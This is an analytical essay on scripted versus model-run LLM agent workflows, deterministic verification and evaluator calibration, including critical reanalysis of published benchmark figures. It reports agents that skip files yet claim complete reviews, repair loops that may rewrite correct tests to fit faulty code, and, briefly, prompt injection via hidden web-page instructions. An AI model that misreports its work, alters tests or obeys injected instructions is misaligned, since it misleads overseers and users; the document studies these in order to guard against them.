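The benefit depends on how often the model makes wrong control decisions. Suppose a job needs 50 of them, roughly the number that Qiu and colleagues count in planning a seven-day trip, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. Suppose it also needs eight leaf calls, each right 97% of the time. If all the errors are independent, the chance of a flawless run is

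0.99^50 × 0.97^8 ≈ 0.605 × 0.784 ≈ 0.47

If correct code makes the 50 decisions, the first factor becomes 1 and the chance of an error-free run rises from 47% to 78%. Leaf errors are as common as before, so 22% of runs still contain at least one.

The same calculation gives very different results for better models and longer jobs.

| Accuracy of each control decision | Flawless runs, 50 decisions | Flawless runs, 200 decisions |
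|---|---|---|
| 99% | 47.4% | 10.5% |
| 99.9% | 74.6% | 64.2% |
| 99.99% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| Scripted | 78.4% | 78.4% |

Qi and colleagues argue that a better model can't replace a script, since only a loop written in code is guaranteed to run eight times. They are right about the guarantee, but its practical benefit shrinks as models improve. If a model makes 50 decisions with 99.99% accuracy on each, a script raises the chance of getting them all right by less than half a percentage point.

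Some jobs are harder than others, so real errors are not independent, and flawless runs are more common than the calculation suggests. A model that gets 99.9% of control decisions right on half of its jobs and 98.1% on the other half still averages 99%. But it makes all 50 decisions correctly on about 67% of jobs, compared with 60.5% if every job were equally hard.

Errors within a run also affect one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs, in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. An average accuracy that includes the steps after such an error understates the model's accuracy before the error. This calculation should instead use the accuracy of each step when all the earlier steps were correct.

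A run can also contain errors and still end in a correct answer. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found process errors in 36.9% of successful runs by agents that research a question and write up the answer. Error rates were relatively low in steps that retrieved material and much higher in steps that made a decision or finalised the answer. Scripting only retrieval, the easiest part of the job to script, may therefore remove only a small share of the errors.

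### LLM-as-Code and the Source Code Agent

Two designs apply this approach to larger jobs. In LLM-as-Code, which Qi and colleagues published in June 2026, a leaf call looks like any other function in a Python program. The developer writes its name, the types of its inputs and output, and a plain English description of the task. When the program calls the function, the software builds a prompt from these details, sends it to the model and converts the reply into the declared type. The developer can replace the model's reply with a fixed one to test the rest of the program.

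Their example of a larger job is a code review. The program starts one model-based reviewer for each changed file. It then removes duplicate findings and sorts the rest by severity. If one reviewer stalls, the program can retry it, switch to a stronger model or record the file as unreviewed.

Qi and colleagues contrast this with giving a model a long list of rules. One of their lists, for adding a feature to a program, requires an automatic style check before any change is saved to the shared code. They say that models stop following such procedural rules first, because these rules require keeping track of the current step. In a code-run workflow, a line of code runs the style check before the change is saved.

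The model may use any tool it needs within a leaf call, so the program's guarantees don't cover what happens there. If the developer writes a single leaf call with the instruction "research this topic", the model again makes most of the control decisions.

Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba introduced the Source Code Agent in August 2025 and have since revised it. An expert writes the procedure as a program, called a blueprint, and an engine runs it. The model handles tasks such as interpreting an error message, but never chooses which step comes next.

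One blueprint diagnoses servers that have run out of memory. The program finds the affected server, confirms that it is no longer serving users, and copies the contents of its memory to a file. It then analyses that file and the server's logs in parallel, compares the results and looks up similar cases. The model only explains the likely cause and suggests a fix, and an engineer reviews both. The blueprint has 332 lines of code, while a simpler one for leave requests has 87.

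The order of steps matters because copying the memory pauses the server, so the engine blocks the copy while users still depend on that server. Another rule stops the workflow if the comparison step produces nothing useful. When Qiu and colleagues removed that rule as a test, the program passed an empty result to the model, which invented a memory leak to explain it. Every step had run in the right order, so a fixed path can still lead to a hallucination if the program doesn't check what it passes to the model.

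Both teams limit their claims to tasks with a known structure. They accept that a model-run workflow may be better for open-ended problems.

### Who fixes the path, and when

In another design, plan-then-execute, a model writes the whole plan before any step runs, and a separate part of the system carries it out. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) explains that this second part can be a simple loop or another agent. A simple loop follows the plan exactly, even if the plan is wrong. If the model lists only seven of the eight pages, the loop fetches only those seven. Some systems let the model revise the plan during the run, which makes them more flexible but gives the model back some control over the steps.

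Planning first also has a security benefit. The plan already exists by the time the system reads a web page, so a hidden instruction on the page, such as one to email someone the user's files, can't add a step. It can still corrupt the content of a planned step, such as the text of an email.

An agent given a plan often doesn't follow it. Oota and colleagues gave models' plans to a general-purpose agent that chose one action at a time. On three of four benchmarks, the agent completed the planned steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. On the fourth, the range was 42% to 68%. The agent followed long plans least often. On the first three benchmarks, it followed at most about 11% of plans with more than ten steps. Some departures may have been sensible reactions to new information, but a user can't assume that every planned step ran.

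In LangGraph, the developer defines the workflow as a graph. Each node is a step, which may call a model, and the connections determine which step comes next. A connection can be fixed, or a function can choose between several next steps. That function can base its choice on a model's reply. By default, a run stops with an error after 25 rounds of steps.

Qi and colleagues consider LangGraph the closest design to their own, but object that the developer must define the whole graph in advance and that all the nodes share the same stored data. LangGraph's current documentation describes a feature called Send that makes the contrast between the designs less sharp. Send runs the same node once for each item on a list, with separate input for each, even if the list's length isn't known until the run. In one of LangChain's examples, a model divides a report into sections and the program starts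 one writer for each. The program ensures that every listed section has a writer, but not that the list is complete.

*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different problem, the wording of the prompts. The developer writes the workflow in ordinary Python and describes each model call by its inputs and outputs. An optimiser then tries different prompts and worked examples, and keeps those that score best on a measure the developer supplies. This can make the individual model calls more accurate, which scripting the workflow doesn't do. But the result depends on the quality of the measure. If the measure is a lenient model judge, the optimiser may settle on prompts whose errors the judge accepts.

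A sample program on the DSPy website checks the facts in a news article. One model call lists the article's claims, and a loop then calls the model for a verdict on each. The loop covers every listed claim, but the sample passes in the article itself as the source, so a verdict of "supported" means only that the article contains the claim.

Agent Script, which Salesforce released for general use in February 2026, mixes scripted steps and model reasoning in one file. Salesforce's *Agent Script Flow of Control* gives the example of a late package. The program looks up the delivery date and adds it to the prompt. It then checks whether the package is late and, if so, adds an instruction to apologise. The model receives the prompt only after these steps, and then writes to the customer.

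The script can also hide actions from the model. In a bank transfer, for example, the action that moves the money doesn't appear in the model's list of tools until code has checked the accounts, the limit and the balance. This is a much stronger safeguard than telling the model to check the balance first. But the model may still decide which part of the script a request belongs to and which of the available actions to take.

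Salesforce's documentation also shows that a line in a script doesn't always run. The engine skips code placed after the model's reasoning if the model shows the customer the output of certain actions. If the condition for offering an action remains true after the action has run, the model may repeat it indefinitely. A developer therefore has to know how the engine runs the script.

| Design | Who fixes the path | When |
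|---|---|---|
| Model-run loop | The model | One step at a time, during the run |
| Plan-then-execute | The model | Before the first step, with later revisions in some systems |
| LangGraph | The developer draws the graph, and code or a model's reply chooses between the connections | The graph before the run, the choices during it |
| DSPy | The developer, while an optimiser adjusts the prompts | Before the run |
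| Source Code Agent | An expert, with branches that depend on measured values | Before the run |
| LLM-as-Code | The developer writes the functions and branches, and the model's answers can choose between them | The rules before the run, the exact path during it |
| Agent Script | The author for scripted steps, the model for the rest | Partly before the run, partly during it |

### Moving a workflow into code

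A team doesn't have to choose one design at the start. At Imprint, the company in *Building an internal agent*, a single setting determines whether a model or a script coordinates a workflow, and both can use the same tools and data. Engineers review each script as they would any other code.

A script that never calls the model could replace the workflow that wrongly marked code changes as merged. None of the steps needs judgment, because the code-hosting service already records whether a change has been merged. According to the account, a coding agent can almost always turn the prompt for such a workflow into a working script on the first attempt.

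*Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a similar progression in IT operations, but extracts the script from the logs of successful agent runs. It estimates that a job uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) when an agent runs it, 1,000 to 5,000 when code runs it and calls a model for certain steps, and none when code does every step.

A team that starts with the model avoids scripting workflows the model already handles well enough. The team can also see which steps a job needs before scripting them. But users may be the first to encounter the errors, as Imprint's staff were.

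## Checks that do not rely on a model

Whether a script or a model chooses the next step is separate from whether code or a model checks the result. A script can control the order of steps but ask a model whether each summary is correct, and those verdicts still have the model's blind spots. Models can also run every step while ordinary code decides whether to accept the result.

| | A model gives the verdict | Ordinary code gives the verdict |
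|---|---|---|
| **Code chooses the next step** | A script asks a model whether each summary is correct | A script searches each page for the sentence quoted from it |
| **A model chooses the next step** | An agent asks another agent to review its report | Agents write a proof however they like, and a proof checker accepts or rejects it |

A deterministic check doesn't depend on training data, so it can catch errors that every model evaluator accepts. Adding one therefore raises the limit on how many errors repeated checks can catch. But each deterministic check tests only a narrow property, and people easily take a pass to mean more than it does.

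### What a pass establishes

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A source or file exists | The address or identifier leads to something | Whether it is the right document, and what it contains |
| A quotation matches | These words are in the document | Whether they support the claim |
| Recomputed arithmetic | The result follows from the inputs | Whether the inputs and the formula are right |
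| Types and ranges | The value has a permitted form and size | Whether it is the true value |
| Executed tests | The program gives the expected outputs for the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether the expected outputs are right |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |

Even checking that a cited paper exists takes some care. Most academic papers have a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the publisher's page. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark of faulty references, includes references with real identifiers that belong to a different work. A program that only tests whether the DOI leads somewhere would accept these references, so it should also compare the title and authors in the reference with those registered for the DOI. The comparison should allow some differences, because a paper's year often changes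 between the preprint and the final version.

A quotation can be exact and still mislead. If a page says "it would be wrong to conclude that the bridge is unsafe", a program that searches the page for "the bridge is unsafe" will find it. A program can also catch arithmetic errors, such as a claim that profit rose by 20%, from 40 million to 50 million, when the rise was 25%. But it will accept a correct calculation that uses pre-tax figures when the user wanted after-tax ones. A range check would reject 2091 as the year the bridge opened, but it would accept 1912 even if that were wrong.

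### Checking the cited report

To use these checks on the report about eight web pages, the developer has to change what the model returns. Each finding now needs a claim and the exact sentence from the page that supports it. The program can then run a few lines like these on every page:

```
text = tidy(page)        # make spacing and quotation marks uniform

for finding in summary.findings:
    if tidy(finding.quote) is not in text:
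        finding.verdict = "rejected"
    else if finding.claim has a number that finding.quote lacks:
        finding.verdict = "unresolved"
    else:
        finding.verdict = "quotation verified"
```

The invented figure in the summary of page three no longer passes the check, because either the supporting sentence isn't on the page or it doesn't contain the figure. The second case doesn't prove that the figure was invented, since the model may have legitimately turned "half" into "50%". If a later call writes up the findings as prose and attributes one from page six to page two, the program can detect the error by searching page two for the supporting sentence.

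A false statement on page seven of a source passes all of these checks because the page does contain it. A finding also passes if it leaves out a condition that the page gives two sentences later. Searching for the quoted sentences will not reveal that the report missed the most important result on page four.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared how often cited links work with how often the linked pages support the claims. Fourteen models searched the web and wrote reports with citations. Ordinary code extracted each citation and tried the link, and a model judge then decided whether the page supported the claim. The researchers had calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts themselves.

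| Model | Links that worked | Claims the cited page supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 38.9% |

When the models searched more, a smaller share of their claims was supported. The judge found support for 79% of GPT-5.4's claims when the model could make at most two tool calls, but for 17% when the limit was 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The percentages of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout, so a developer who monitored only those would have missed the decline.

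The support figures are probably somewhat too low, because the judge counted uncertain cases as failures. The code that extracts citations also treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, though the model may have cited the page for only some of them. The code applies this rule consistently, but the rule can still be wrong. Newer models may also do better. Still, nearly every citation in these reports passed the link check, so passing it is very weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

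### Verified, rejected and unresolved

A program sometimes can't complete a check, for example because the page is behind a login or the document is a scan with no searchable text. It therefore needs three possible results: "verified" if the check ran and passed, "rejected" if it ran and failed, and "unresolved" if the program didn't have what it needed to complete the check.

Counting missing evidence as a pass would favour the claims that are hardest to check. A generator that invented a source nobody can open would do better than one that cited a real page but misquoted one word. The program would also approve everything whenever the network failed.

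Counting missing evidence as proof of an error is also a mistake. *Cited but Not Verified* gives a score of zero both to a dead link and to a page that blocks the program. That may be acceptable in an average over thousands of citations, but it can misjudge an individual citation. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a program searched for 9,012 checkable references from 50 survey papers about AI. It verified 8,645 and found another 41 real works with faulty identifiers. The remaining 326 went through a second pass and then to people, who found 13 fabrications and could not settle 4 cases. If the program had labeled all 326 as fabricated, about 95% of those labels would have been false. Many of the references were to blog posts, theses and other works that scholarly databases often omit.

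In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five ready-made reference checkers on documents that contained invented references. The tools often gave useful early warnings, but they misread some references, had gaps in their databases, and gave inconsistent results.

In a small simulation from July 2026, a rule-based check had the opposite problem and let too much through. The program gave each citation 100 points, subtracted points for the source's age, a suspicious web domain and signs of conspiracy content, and rejected any citation that fell below a threshold. One run drew 100 citations from a mixed set, about 48 of them genuine and 52 fabricated. The program rejected 19 citations, all of them fabricated, and accepted the other 33 or so fabricated ones.

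The program rejected 19 of the 52 fabricated citations and none of the 48 genuine ones. Its precision, the share of its rejections that were correct, was 1.00, and its recall, the share of fabricated citations that it rejected, was 0.37. It accepted the other 33 fabricated citations, which made up about 41% of all the citations it accepted. Acceptance by the program multiplies the odds that a citation is genuine by about 1.6, compared with 1.8 for the lenient model evaluator that accepts 90% of correct drafts and half of the wrong ones.

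The experimenter wrote the fabricated entries by hand and aimed the rules at conspicuous misinformation. The fabricated sources also differed in age from the genuine ones. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence of how the rules would perform on real citations. The rules checked for signs of an untrustworthy source and didn't look the source up in a registry. A model's invented reference usually looks like an ordinary paper, so the rules might catch even fewer of those.

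A program like this can justify rejecting a citation but not calling it verified, so "no objection found" would be a more accurate label. Its failures are easy to trace, though, because the log shows which penalties applied to each fabricated citation that passed, and a developer can add the missing rule.

### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

Running a test is deterministic, but someone has to decide what the right output is. If a model misreads "profit" as profit before tax, it will write a program that calculates profit before tax and a test that expects the same, so the incorrect program will pass every time.

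*Coding Triangle* (2025) compared models' scores on tests they wrote themselves with their scores on the true tests. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its solutions scored up to 40% higher than on the true tests. When it supplied only random inputs and correct solutions provided the outputs, its solutions scored at most 5% higher. This suggests that the expected outputs are the larger problem, although the inputs differed too. On one problem that a model failed completely, its solution still passed all the tests it had written. The models' tests did catch some of their errors.

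*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 small programs from short task descriptions, and a separate set of hand-written tests found bugs in 30 of them. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote its own tests without seeing the code, and only its instructions varied.

| What the test-writing model received | Buggy programs caught, out of 30 |
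|---|---|
| The task description | 0 |
| The description, and a request to plan the tests first | 2 |
| The description, and a request for twice as many tests | 3 |
| The description, and a request to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The specification as a list of rules, with one test for each | 30 |

Neither planning nor extra tests helped much, because the model kept testing ordinary inputs, but the specification did help. The comparison overstates its benefit, though, because the models that wrote the programs hadn't seen the specification either, and some of the "bugs" broke rules that nobody had given them. The experiment mostly shows the value of information that the generator lacked, much as Huang and colleagues found when they reran *Self-Refine*. The tasks were also small, and their descriptions deliberately left out edge cases.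 On eight tasks where the algorithm was the hard part, the models made no errors, so there were no bugs for the tests to catch.

Tests written without a specification also rejected correct programs. One task was to turn a positive whole number into a spreadsheet column name. All three sets of tests written in response to a request for edge cases included zero as an input and expected an error, which the specification didn't require. Across three tasks of this kind, such tests rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests based on the specification never did.

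A checking loop may change a program to satisfy a wrong test. One program had to write durations in short form, with an hour as "1h", but its tests expected "1h 0m 0s". The loop revised the program until it produced the longer form. Haeri and Ghelichi also warn that a loop that can edit both the code and the tests may rewrite a correct test to fit faulty code. A harness can prevent this by locking the tests before repair begins so that the generator cannot change them.

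Tests based on a specification inherit its faults. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught 6 of the 30 buggy programs instead of all 30. When they added wrong rules that defined the bugs as correct behavior, the tests still caught all 30, but 15 of 87 tests checked for the wrong result.

*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined a sample of 100 invalid model-written tests to find out why they were wrong. The most common fault, found in 28 of them, was expecting behaviour that the specification didn't require. Another 15 were based on a misunderstanding of the function's purpose, and 12 on a misreading of an edge case. An evaluator that misread the task in the same way would probably approve these tests.

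Tests written by people can also miss errors. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) asked models to write postconditions, which are formal statements of what must be true when a program finishes. The hand-written tests exercised every branch of the code, but 9.6% of the Claude 3.7 answers that passed them failed when the researchers added automatically generated tests.

### A thousand agents and a proof checker

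A proof covers every case, so proof checkers avoid the problem of untested inputs. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a formal statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents running a Claude model wrote the proof in 11 days.

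The agents in a second run had much more freedom. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. They received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 lemmas from the September proof. One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. They decided how to prove the statements and organise themselves, and used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes.

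In this very large model-run workflow, an agent's opinion that it had proved something did not count. The agent had to submit a Lean proof to the shared repository, where a grader checked it.

In the September run, a model reviewer's false accept could waste time without putting an error into the final theorem. Agents reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, and some of the reviews were wrong. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, one agent approved a false lemma on the last day because it had argued a case instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample. If nobody had noticed, the agents might have spent hours on the lemma, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of it.

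The platform used in September marked the theorem "Proved" after checking each piece separately, assuming that the statements each piece depended on were true. One agent told the team that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Anthropic then recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform as a single project. That build fails if any step is missing or if the proof uses an axiom beyond Lean's standard three. A second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof.

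None of this shows that the formal statement means what people mean by Fermat's Last Theorem, since Lean would also accept a proof of an easier statement. A separate tool therefore confirmed that the proved statement exactly matches one in a reference file, and the build also derives the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Someone still has to read the reference statement and agree that it is the right one, which is easy here because the theorem fits on one line.

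The intermediate results are harder to interpret. The proof includes results named after Mazur, Ribet and Wiles, but only in the restricted forms it needs. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. A reader who knew only their names and that the kernel had accepted them would think the agents had proved much more than they did.

With software, the formal statement, or specification, is often longer, and a model may write it. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In one example, Dafny verified a program against postconditions that were too weak because they also allowed results below −1. To catch such errors, the researchers added ordinary tests with known answers, but used them to check the specification instead of the program. Some of these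 tests contain wrong answers that the specification should rule out. If the verifier accepts one, the specification is too weak and the model has to try again.

### Judgments that still need a model

Whether page six of a cited report supports a finding is a matter of judgment, not something a program can formally prove, but code can make that judgment easier. The program sends an evaluator one claim, the sentence quoted for it and the paragraphs around that sentence. The evaluator then decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, instead of judging the accuracy of the whole report.

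An evaluator with the passage in its prompt doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training, and a person can check its verdict in a minute. But the evaluator can still misread the passage in the same way as the generator. MirageCheck's narrow questions about medical images, for instance, still left many false accepts. A team that relies on such verdicts should measure how often its evaluator is wrong.

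That takes a set of labelled cases. People judge a sample of the generator's real outputs, and the evaluator judges the same ones without seeing the labels. Comparing the verdicts gives the evaluator's true-accept and false-accept rates. The observed pass rate on new outputs mixes the two:

observed rate = true pass rate × true-accept rate + (1 − true pass rate) × false-accept rate

Solving for the true pass rate gives

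true pass rate = (observed rate − false-accept rate) / (true-accept rate − false-accept rate)

Suppose an evaluator passes 80% of outputs, and the labelled cases show that it accepts 95% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. The true pass rate is then (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 73%. About 86% of the outputs the evaluator accepted are correct, but the formula doesn't identify which ones.

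Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that it is unreliable with few labelled cases. If the 40% in the example came from 50 wrong outputs, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 54%, and the corrected pass rate could be anywhere from 64% to 78%. A poor evaluator makes the estimate even less reliable. The medical-image models accepted right answers only about ten percentage points more often than wrong ones, so the formula would divide by about 0.1, multiplying any error in the observed rate by about ten.

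Shen and colleagues reduce the problem by estimating all three rates together and keeping the evaluator's two rates within a range that is plausible given the labelled cases. This adds a little bias but makes the estimates steadier. A further version groups the outputs by the evaluator's confidence, since one pair of rates rarely fits both easy and hard cases. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tested, and helped most when labels were scarce.

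The correction also assumes that the evaluator's error rates are the same on new outputs as on the labelled ones. That assumption may have failed if the corrected pass rate is impossible. For instance, an observed pass rate of 35% with a false-accept rate of 40% would give a negative result. Often, though, the assumption fails and the result still looks plausible. A better generator makes errors that are harder to catch, so after an upgrade the true false-accept rate may be 55% while the team still uses 40%. If the observed pass rate were then 80%, about 63% of the outputs would be right, but the formula would give 73%. The team needs to label a new sample whenever it changes the generator, the evaluator or the kind of task.

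## Whether code-run workflows make fewer errors

Studies of whether scripted workflows reduce errors measure different things. Some count false content, the usual meaning of hallucination. Others count process errors, broken constraints (such as a trip that exceeds its budget) or completed tasks. Most measure broken constraints or completed tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about hallucination.

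### How often agents skip steps

A script helps most if agents often skip steps without one. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this by asking twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of proofs. All the files fitted into each model's context window, and the agents decided how to work. Ordinary code then checked the log to see whether the model had received at least one line unique to each file.

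In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), at least one file failed even that lenient test. Claude Fable 5 did best, but covered every file in only 47 of 100 runs. According to a model judge, 409 of the final reports from the incomplete runs claimed a complete review, 213 didn't mention the gap and 152 disclosed it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file.

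These are process errors and false reports about them. Looping over the files in code would prevent skips, and the program could write the list of files from its log. But Smyth and colleagues did not test a code-run version, so their results show how much room there is for improvement but don't measure how many more defects a script would find. Newer models may also skip fewer files.

### Broken rules in travel plans

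The most detailed results for a code-run workflow come from the Source Code Agent, in which an expert's program chooses every step. Qiu and colleagues tested it on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a system plans trips from a fixed set of flights, hotels and restaurants. TravelPlanner measures whether each plan obeys commonsense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, and hard constraints, such as the user's budget.

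The main comparison was with ATLAS, a planner that Choi, Yoon and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name. With Claude Sonnet 4 in both systems, 35.56% of the Source Code Agent's plans passed every test, compared with 18.00% of ATLAS's. Qiu and colleagues count 11 violations of commonsense rules for the Source Code Agent and 275 for ATLAS, but 336 violations of hard constraints for the Source Code Agent and 265 for ATLAS. They attribute this contrast to the program, which concentrates on enforcing the commonsense rules.

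These figures can't all be right. The paper reports them for 1,000 test tasks, but only 54.44% of the Source Code Agent's plans obeyed every commonsense rule. About 456 plans must therefore have broken at least one rule, which means at least that many violations, not 11. Similarly, ATLAS's pass rate of 31.00% implies at least 690 violations, not 275.

The pass rates don't seem to come from 1,000 tasks either. They are 54.44% for commonsense rules, 38.89% for hard constraints and 35.56% for everything together. These match 98, 70 and 64 plans out of 180, the number of tasks in TravelPlanner's validation set. None of them can be an average of three runs on 1,000 tasks, although the paper describes them that way. Even if the paper used the validation set, its violation count would still not fit these rates, because 82 of the 180 plans would have broken a commonsense rule.

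If the Source Code Agent's results come from the validation set, the fair comparison is with ATLAS's results on the same set. Choi and colleagues report those separately, along with results for a version of ATLAS that received two of the benchmark's odder rules as text. These rules forbid repeating a restaurant and mixing flights with driving.

| System, with Claude Sonnet 4 | Obeyed all commonsense rules | Met all hard constraints | Passed everything |
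|---|---|---|---|
| Source Code Agent | 54.44% | 38.89% | 35.56% |
| ATLAS, test set | 31.00% | 42.00% | 18.00% |
| ATLAS, validation set | 37.78% | 38.89% | 23.33% |
| ATLAS, validation set, with two rules as text | 48.33% | 47.22% | 33.33% |

On this reading, the Source Code Agent produced 64 fully correct plans and ATLAS produced 42, so the lead is real but much smaller than the reported doubling. When ATLAS was given the two rules as text, it produced 60. The remaining difference of four plans out of 180 could easily be due to chance.

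The table also shows that the gain came from the commonsense rules that the Source Code Agent's program enforced. On the validation set, the agent was no better than ATLAS at meeting hard constraints. One commonsense rule tests for hallucination by forbidding details that aren't in the supplied data, but it isn't among the four rules for which Qiu and colleagues report no violations.

They also conclude that the Source Code Agent's advantage grows with the length of the trip, because its pass rate is 2.3 times that of ATLAS on three-day trips (52.1% against 22.3%) and 3.2 times on seven-day trips (24.6% against 7.8%). In percentage points, however, its lead shrinks from 29.8 to 16.8. ATLAS's rates for the different trip lengths also average 13.8% across all the tasks, which doesn't match the 18.00% in the main results. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Source Code Agent scored 40.00% and ATLAS scored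 35.00%, but ATLAS's score is from the test set. ATLAS scored 44.44% on the validation set, so the ranking may reverse if the Source Code Agent's score is from the validation set.

### The same rules as text

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the Source Code Agent had won only because an expert had given it rules that its rivals lacked. They wrote out all the rules in their program as text and added them to the rivals' prompts. On 100 tasks, the Source Code Agent still scored highest, at 37.20, and ATLAS scored 24.50. CodeAct, an agent that writes its actions as code, scored 19.00. ReAct, the standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, scored 17.00.

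This is the right kind of experiment, because a model that has read a rule can still break it. But the scores don't match their stated definition, which is the average of the share of commonsense rules a plan obeys and the share of hard constraints it meets. In the main results, the Source Code Agent's shares are 92.71% and 49.76%, so it should score about 71, not 37. ReAct should score about 62 even without the extra rules.

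The scores look more like the percentage of plans that pass everything, but a single run on 100 tasks would give whole-number percentages. The significance test also fits the stated measure poorly, since McNemar's test compares paired yes-or-no outcomes and the paper describes a continuous score. Until someone clarifies what the numbers measure, the 12.7-point gap is weak evidence.

ATLAS is also largely a code-run workflow. Its main algorithm is a set of nested loops with fixed limits. The program calls one model to search, another to list the constraints, a third to write a plan and a fourth to check it, and whether it tries again depends on the checker's verdict. The Source Code Agent's lead over ATLAS is therefore mostly evidence about keeping rules in code instead of asking a model to check them. ReAct is a better example of a model-run workflow, but it also differs from the Source Code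 Agent in almost every other respect.

### Experiments and household tasks

Qiu and colleagues also measured task success in two simulated environments, again using only Claude Sonnet 4. In ScienceWorld, an agent carries out school science experiments through text commands. The Source Code Agent completed 17 of 30 tasks and ReAct completed 13. The Source Code Agent also needed fewer steps, averaging 16.6 to ReAct's 22.3.

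A lead of four tasks in a single run is weak evidence. The paper also reports an average success rate of 70.4% over three runs, with a spread of only 1.9 points, but the run in the comparison scored 56.7%. That run can't have been one of the three, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

ALFWorld is a set of household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The Source Code Agent completed 130 of 134, compared with 122 for ReAct and 128 for two agents that could reflect on their failures and try up to three times. Here the Source Code Agent took more steps than ReAct, averaging 16.8 compared with 14.0.

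The gains are modest and consistent with how easily the tasks can be scripted. ALFWorld tasks follow a few fixed templates that are easy to write as a program. Some ScienceWorld tasks, such as growing plants or working out patterns of inheritance, require discoveries that the expert can't script in advance, and both agents failed them.

### Two systems in production

The Source Code Agent also diagnoses faults in two live systems at Alibaba. These deployments are some of the best evidence about fabricated explanations, although they aren't controlled trials.

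The first program handles about 40 groups of memory failures a week on Java servers. Engineers recorded roughly six unsafe copies a quarter before the program began blocking memory copies on servers still in use, and none afterwards. If the underlying rate had stayed at six, a quarter without any would occur by chance about once in 400 quarters. The program reduced process errors by blocking the unsafe action itself.

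The second system groups crash reports from an Android app and drafts tickets for engineers, handling about 800 groups a day. The share of false-positive tickets fell from roughly 30% to 8%. This comes closer to measuring false content, since the earlier tickets could include invented causes. Qiu and colleagues credit the drop to two guards. If the program can't match the crash to a place in the source code, it sends the case to a person instead of having the model guess which team owns it. If it finds no code change that might have caused the crash, it doesn't write a ticket.

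When Qiu and colleagues removed guards, the fabrications returned. The crash workflow pointed engineers to a file that didn't exist, much as the memory workflow had reported a leak that didn't exist. They say the structure doesn't make the model more accurate. They don't report how many runs they tried without the guards.

The before-and-after figures could also reflect other changes made at the same time. The false-positive rate depends on which cases reach the model. If the program sends the hardest crashes to people, the remaining tickets will be more accurate even if the model is no better than before. A company may want that, but judging the trade-off requires knowing how many more cases people now handle, which the paper doesn't report.

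### Fifteen steps on a desktop

LLM-as-Code, where a developer's functions control the run and call the model for judgments, has only one set of published results. Qi and colleagues built an agent that operates a computer's graphical interface and measured its success in three domains of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent scored 86.8% overall and used at most 15 steps per task. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps.

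Those two overall scores aren't comparable, because no single set of weights for the three domains produces both. One rival, OpenAPA, has an overall score above the mean of its three domain scores, while the LLM-as-Code agent's overall score is below the mean of its own three. The leaderboard's overall scores probably include other domains, so comparing the three domains separately is safer.

| Domain | Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 100 steps | LLM-as-Code with the same model, up to 15 steps |
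|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 78.5% | 93.5% |
| Tasks across several applications | 60.2% | 80.0% |
| Operating system | 91.7% | 100.0% |

The gains are still large, between 8 and 20 percentage points. But Qi and colleagues took the rival agents' scores from the leaderboard instead of running those agents under the same conditions, and they designed their own agent for these three domains. They also report no ablation that gives the model control of the steps and keeps everything else the same, so the improvement could come from the scripted loop, from better tools for reading the screen, or from knowledge of the tasks built into the functions. The step limits are also hard to compare, because one step in a scripted agent may do more than one step in a model-run agent.

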